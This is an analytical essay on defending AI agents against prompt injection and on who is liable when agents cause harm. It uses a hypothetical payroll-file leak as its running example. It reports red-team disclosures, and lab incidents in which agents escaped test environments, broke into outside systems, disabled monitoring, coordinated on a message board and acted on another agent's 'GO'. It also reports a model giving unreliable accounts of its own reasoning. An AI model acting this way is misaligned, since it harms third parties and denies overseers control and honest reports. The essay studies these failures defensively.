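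Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a sandbox would not make an agent that writes code to analyze a company's databases any less useful, although data could still leak through the agent's answers and charts. Other agents need more connections, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability. Users may also have to turn the sandbox on themselves. The security company Sophos cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose documentation calls its optional sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

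A sandbox does little to protect an agent whose job is to communicate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox lets the agent send email, an attacker can get sensitive data out in a plausible message, so such a sandbox would not have stopped the payroll leak.

### Asking the user

The simplest protection to add is a confirmation step, in which the agent stops before a risky action and waits for the user to approve it. In principle this lets the agent keep all its abilities, but it only works if the user reads each request carefully, which may be hard to sustain when there are dozens a day.

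Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. According to the website Hyrax, when Anthropic tested people with commands known to be dangerous, they caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it used the comparison to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier, but the gap is very large.

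Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that people read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. That may be right, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring to do the job another way.

Confirmation also depends on what the user can see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a user can review a draft fairly easily on a desktop computer but would struggle to do so with a voice assistant. Even a careful reader may miss data that an attacker has made the agent hide in an ordinary-looking message. A company that relies on confirmation should therefore ask for it rarely and show the user exactly what will be sent and to whom.

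### The payroll assistant redesigned

Most of these designs rank high in the Action Hierarchy, which orders fixes by how little they depend on people being careful. A refund cap, for example, is a forcing function. But not all of the designs would have protected the salary file.

| Change to the assistant | Effect on the payroll attack | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| No sending or drive search while it summarizes mail | The assistant can't find the file or send it | Stronger |
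| Plan fixed before it reads any mail (CaMeL) | The stranger's email can't add a search or a message | Stronger |
| Reader list attached to the file (FIDES) | Software refuses to send the file to an outsider | Stronger, if the list is right |
| Sandbox and network limits | None, because the assistant may send mail | Stronger, but only for other routes |
| Alert when a payroll file is about to leave the company | The manager has a good chance of noticing | Intermediate |
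| Approval for every message | The manager may click through | Weaker |

Approval for every message belongs in the weakest tier, where the hierarchy puts double checks, and the results from Claude Code support that placement. A rare alert is closer to the software alerts in the middle tier. The Rule of Two has no fixed place, because a company can satisfy it either by removing a tool, which is a strong fix, or by keeping all three properties and relying on a person's approval.

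The company should start by limiting the tools available for each type of request, which is cheap and would have stopped the attack. When the manager wants the assistant to send something, a reader list on the payroll folder would protect the most important files without restricting her other correspondence. If she regularly sends figures to an outside accountant, an administrator can add the accountant to the list. The alert should then appear only a few times a year, in unusual cases such as a new auditor.

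After these changes, a stranger's email could still make the summary misleading. The company has to protect against that in the process that uses the summary. For example, it could require staff to phone a supplier on a number they already have before changing payment details.

### Objections to the designs

One objection to the strongest designs is that they make agents much less useful. An agent that completes half its tasks instead of 84% may not be worth running, and users who find the restrictions annoying will look for ways to remove them. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission request, though Anthropic considers using it unsafe in most situations.

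The loss can also grow as an agent works, because a label never becomes less strict by itself. If an assistant opens the salary file, everything it writes afterward in the same session may count as payroll data, including a note to a caterer about lunch. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated it in teams of agents, without using language models. Label creep was less severe when agents could communicate directly and when only certain agents handled sensitive tools. But no arrangement eliminated it, so they conclude that designers also need safe ways to relax a label.

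Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they recommend building agents that do less. Later evidence is a little more hopeful, because stronger models tend to lose fewer tasks under CaMeL. But stronger models are also harder to manipulate without it, so CaMeL prevents fewer attacks. A strict design is easiest to justify where a single successful attack would be very expensive, as with a payroll folder.

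Some tasks are harder to protect because they require the agent to act on untrusted text. A user may ask it to pay the bill in an attached file, or to do everything on a to-do list that other people can edit. Ma and colleagues found that, without a defense, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for two groups of more precise requests. Progent and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. Progent did so partly because it often restricted the agent to reading when the request was vague, which would also block many legitimate actions.

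Whether an agent can follow a fixed plan depends on its job. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. An office assistant can therefore follow a fixed plan most of the time, but an agent that pays bills often can't. Its designers would have to rely on other limits, such as a maximum payment amount and a list of approved payees.

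Each of these designs also depends on how well it is configured. According to manveerc, Google's Antigravity coding tool exposed users' cloud credentials because its list of approved sites was too permissive. Cline's agent had few permissions on GitHub, but it shared files with the release process. Even correct policies can fail if the software that enforces them has a fault. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's program can leave a value marked as trusted when it depends on untrusted data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a verifiable way to generate minimal permissions for each task, but lists problems that must be solved first.

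A company can at least look for such latent conditions before an attack. It can replace the model with a dummy program that requests the most harmful action available at every step, and check which of those actions the system allows.

Finally, defenses may fail together. The agent, the filter on incoming text and the classifier that approves actions may all be language models, so text that misleads one has a fair chance of misleading another. DRIFT, another defense that Ma and colleagues tested, restricts the agent's actions but also relies on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as fixed ones, although the success rate never exceeded 9.0% on the three main models. A human approver isn't fully independent either if the only description of the action comes from the deceived model.

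A refund cap or a reader list doesn't interpret the attacker's text, so a more convincing story has no effect on it. Such limits can still share a weakness if one account controls them all. The agent especially must not have permission to change its own limits, or an attacker who deceives it can ask it to raise the cap first.

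## Who answers for the harm

Employees whose salaries are online may take "system failure" to mean that nobody will answer for the payroll leak. The company can blame the developer's model, the developer can blame the company's settings, and both can blame an attacker nobody will find. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict what the machines will do, and blaming the makers for it seems unfair.

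### Cause, remedy and liability

The worry mixes up what caused the harm, who should change something, and who should pay or face punishment. In the payroll case, the attacker is a cause of the leak but won't fix anything. The company can switch off the sending tool the same day, whether or not leaving it on was careless. Who compensates the employees depends on data protection law, and whether the company can recover the money from the developer depends on their contract.

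Courts often make someone who did nothing wrong pay for harm. In common-law countries, an employer generally has to compensate people injured by an employee's careless driving on the job, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well. A company can therefore owe large damages for a system failure even if no individual deserves blame.

Matthias's gap is also narrower than it looks. In negligence law, the kind of harm usually has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it happened does not. A company that lets an assistant read email from strangers and send files can foresee a leak, even if it can't foresee the particular email that causes it. A gap remains when everyone took reasonable precautions and the attack worked anyway. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the law still has to decide who bears the loss.

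### Why aviation keeps the questions apart

Aviation separates the first two questions from the third by treaty. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains, makes prevention the only objective of an accident investigation and states that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Courts and regulators have to determine those in separate proceedings. The annex also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations. In the United States, parties to a suit for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, though the facts its investigators gathered are available.

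Pilots and engineers have less reason to hide a mistake from someone who isn't building a case against them, which is also the practical argument for a just culture. An investigator who isn't assigning blame can also ask a manufacturer to redesign a lever without implying that the manufacturer was negligent in designing the old one, so the manufacturer has less reason to fight the recommendation.

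The rule mainly burdens the victims. They learn what happened, but must establish who, if anyone, owes them compensation in a second proceeding, which may go over much of the same evidence and can take many years. French investigators published their final report on Air France flight 447 three years after it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, but the criminal case against Air France and Airbus was still in the courts in 2025. The rule also does not stop newspapers from treating a list of causes as a verdict.

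No treaty of this kind covers AI incidents. Developers usually investigate their own, and must then write a report that explains the accident, reassures customers and holds up to scrutiny by opposing lawyers.

### Blame moves to whoever is nearest

Flight 447 is also a main example in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, although the automation had left them out of practice and confused. She uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, for cases where a human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, despite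 having had little control over it.

The payroll manager could easily end up in that position. If the company responds to the leak by making her approve every message, the log will show that she approved the next file the assistant sends to a stranger. People approve most requests by reflex after the first few dozen, so requiring her approval may prevent few leaks while making each one look like her fault. Before blaming her, an investigator should find out whether the screen showed her the file and the recipient, and whether she could have refused without abandoning the day's work.

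A company can also try to blame the software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

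In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

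Nobody had manipulated the chatbot, and the decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia doesn't bind other courts. But California later put a similar principle into a statute, AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

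### Vendors that decline a report

Some vendors have told security researchers that a successful prompt injection is the user's responsibility, or lies outside the threat model, the list of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. Anthropic's reply to Johann Rehberger in August 2026, that Claude Code was behaving as designed, is one example. There are earlier ones:

- In September 2025 the security company FireTail told Google that its Gemini assistant obeyed text that was invisible on the user's screen. Google declined to treat this as a security flaw, on the grounds that an attacker could use it only for social engineering, meaning the deception of people.
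- In October 2025 Rehberger reported that injected content could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope. Its documentation had already advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Five days later the company told Rehberger that such reports were in scope after all and that closing this one had been a mistake.
- In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported that a calendar entry could lead Anthropic's desktop assistant to run an attacker's code through extensions the user had installed. Anthropic placed this outside its threat model, because users choose which extensions to run and what those extensions may do.

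The vendors' reasons have some merit. A coding agent has to run code, so a user who gives it access to a folder has accepted some risk. Programs that pay researchers for finding flaws also need limits, or they would have to pay for every misjudgment by a model. A vendor may decline to pay for a report and still work on the problem.

The reasons for holding users responsible are much weaker when they could not have seen the danger. Nobody can watch out for invisible text, and someone who installs a calendar extension is unlikely to realize that a stranger's invitation might control the computer. Advice to watch the agent also conflicts with its purpose, which is to work while the user does something else. It is reasonable to hold users to a choice that the product explained and that they could practically have made differently, but few of the choices in these cases meet that standard.

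### How the laboratories explain their own incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. No attacker had manipulated these agents with injected content, but the cases are relevant because both companies had to decide in public how much of what happened to attribute to the model and how much to everything around it.

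Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In each, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the internet open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The company wrote that Claude had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were part of the exercise. It cited a culture of blameless postmortems and approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

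A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) kept the finding of operational failure but added two faults in the models. In September the company withdrew its July judgment. It now thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

The change came from experiments on the most serious case. Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed. Researchers restarted the model partway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when shown the same tool results one at a time, without the rest of the run. Anthropic concluded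 that the model had interpreted evidence in a way that let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

The July explanation was therefore too generous to the model. It relied on Claude's written reasoning, which was unreliable, to explain why Claude's actions had seemed reasonable to it at the time. The mistake mattered because if Anthropic had closed the internet connection and done nothing else, it would have kept a model that was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of a simulated version of the test. Two newer models did so in about 30%. The simulation may not predict behavior on real systems, but it gives the company a good reason to work on the model as well.

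One model, an internal research version, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. In the same experiments, researchers reran that model from the same transcript and it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

In OpenAI's larger incident, agents escaped a closed test environment through previously unknown software flaws, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to both the model and its surroundings. Training had rewarded some agents for probing the systems around them. But no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message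 board. The agents were apparently most dangerous when stuck on a problem that may have had no solution.

In one episode that resembles prompt injection, an agent hesitated because it thought an action was unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". The message didn't come from an attacker, but the first agent treated it as permission, much as the payroll assistant treated the stranger's email.

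| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Causes in the model | Biased reading of evidence; recklessness | Cheating on tests; persistence; unauthorized communication; adopting other agents' goals |
| Causes in the environment | Open internet connection; a prompt that denied it and set no limits on targets | Flaws in a shared software service; safeguards and monitors switched off; tasks that may have been impossible |
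| Causes in the organization | Misunderstanding with the test builder; too little checking of connections and logs | Early warnings that did not lead anyone to stop the tests |
| Changes to the model | More training against these behaviors; stricter checks on training tasks | Rewards for stopping safely; training to distrust unauthorized instructions |
| Changes around the model | Stronger isolation; live monitoring that blocks actions; explicit limits in prompts; rules for outside testers | Stronger isolation; required monitoring; clearer rules on who can stop a test |

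Both companies found a mix of causes and made fixes on both sides. They explain the organizational causes least. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and responders traced it to a security test whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The report doesn't explain why that seemed right to them, which is what a CAST investigator would most want to know. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

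An outside review could have filled this gap. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between July 7 and July 13. The missed warnings came in May and June. Anthropic has given METR broader access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. That investigation may show whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, lists this among the questions that the company had not fully answered. In its letter, the office also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic has since found a fourth, from January.

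### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice supplies the details. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that its third draft called for a root cause analysis without describing how to conduct one or what information to use.

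The final code, published in July 2025, is somewhat more specific. Under it, developers report the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. Because the analysis starts from the model's outputs, a developer could probably satisfy the code without explaining why its staff let a test continue.

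The rules may also miss some of the most dangerous models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI never intended to release that model, and the act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market.

A separate article of the act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report and investigate serious incidents. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the main high-risk rules to December 2027 or later, and an assistant that summarizes mail probably isn't high-risk. In Europe, the payroll company's most urgent duty would be to report a leak of personal data to the authorities, which the General Data Protection Regulation normally requires within 72 hours.

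California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers only certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to evade its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, so the payroll leak would not qualify. The act also doesn't require a root cause analysis.

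### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under two older, more general laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It attributes the attack to OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and to a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state is using a systems explanation to accuse the organization that designed the system, although a defendant might hope that such an explanation would dilute the blame.

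No court has ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is close to a substitution test, and Anthropic's incidents give it some support. But a common practice can still be negligent. In the *T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the owners liable even though most tugs had no such radios, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

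The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for a company of this size. The orders and the loss of profits may therefore matter more than the penalties, although counting every misleading statement to a customer as a violation could produce a far larger sum.

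### Whether liability leads to repairs or to silence

Liability gives a developer a reason to fix problems that it can fix more cheaply than anyone else. If a shop's agent gives refunds to dishonest customers and the developer bears none of the loss, only the shop has a financial reason to install a refund cap. Making the developer share the loss would encourage it to build the cap into the product, where every shop would benefit. But if the developer had to cover the whole loss, a shop might let its agent give unlimited refunds. Liability therefore works best when each party pays for the losses caused by decisions it controls.

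An honest postmortem is useful to the other side's lawyers. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Boone reports that the complaint also cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring. A lawyer at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that its next incident report should disclose less.

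A company that stays silent about incidents also takes legal risks. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Employees who are safe from retaliation can make it harder for a company to stay silent. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes several states' demand that OpenAI protect staff who report harmful conduct, and SB 53 gives some employees of AI developers similar protection.

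Some evidence from hospitals suggests that admitting errors need not be ruinous. The University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. The study compared one health system before and after the change, at a time when claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so disclosure may explain only part of the drop. The study also dealt with individual injured patients, who may settle more readily than a state attorney general.

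The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is meant to discourage manufacturers from withholding evidence. It treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. If a court orders a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but it has much less to gain by failing to produce the logs. The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data. It wouldn't help the payroll employees, whose data was leaked but not destroyed or corrupted.

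Adopting aviation's rule that keeps an investigator's analysis out of court would help only partly with AI. Staff could more safely explain why they let a test continue. But after an air crash, a public agency can take the flight recorders and the wreckage, whereas an AI agent's logs usually stay with the companies that built and ran it. Unless the law also required those companies to preserve the logs and hand them over, the rule would mostly protect them from claims by the people they harmed.
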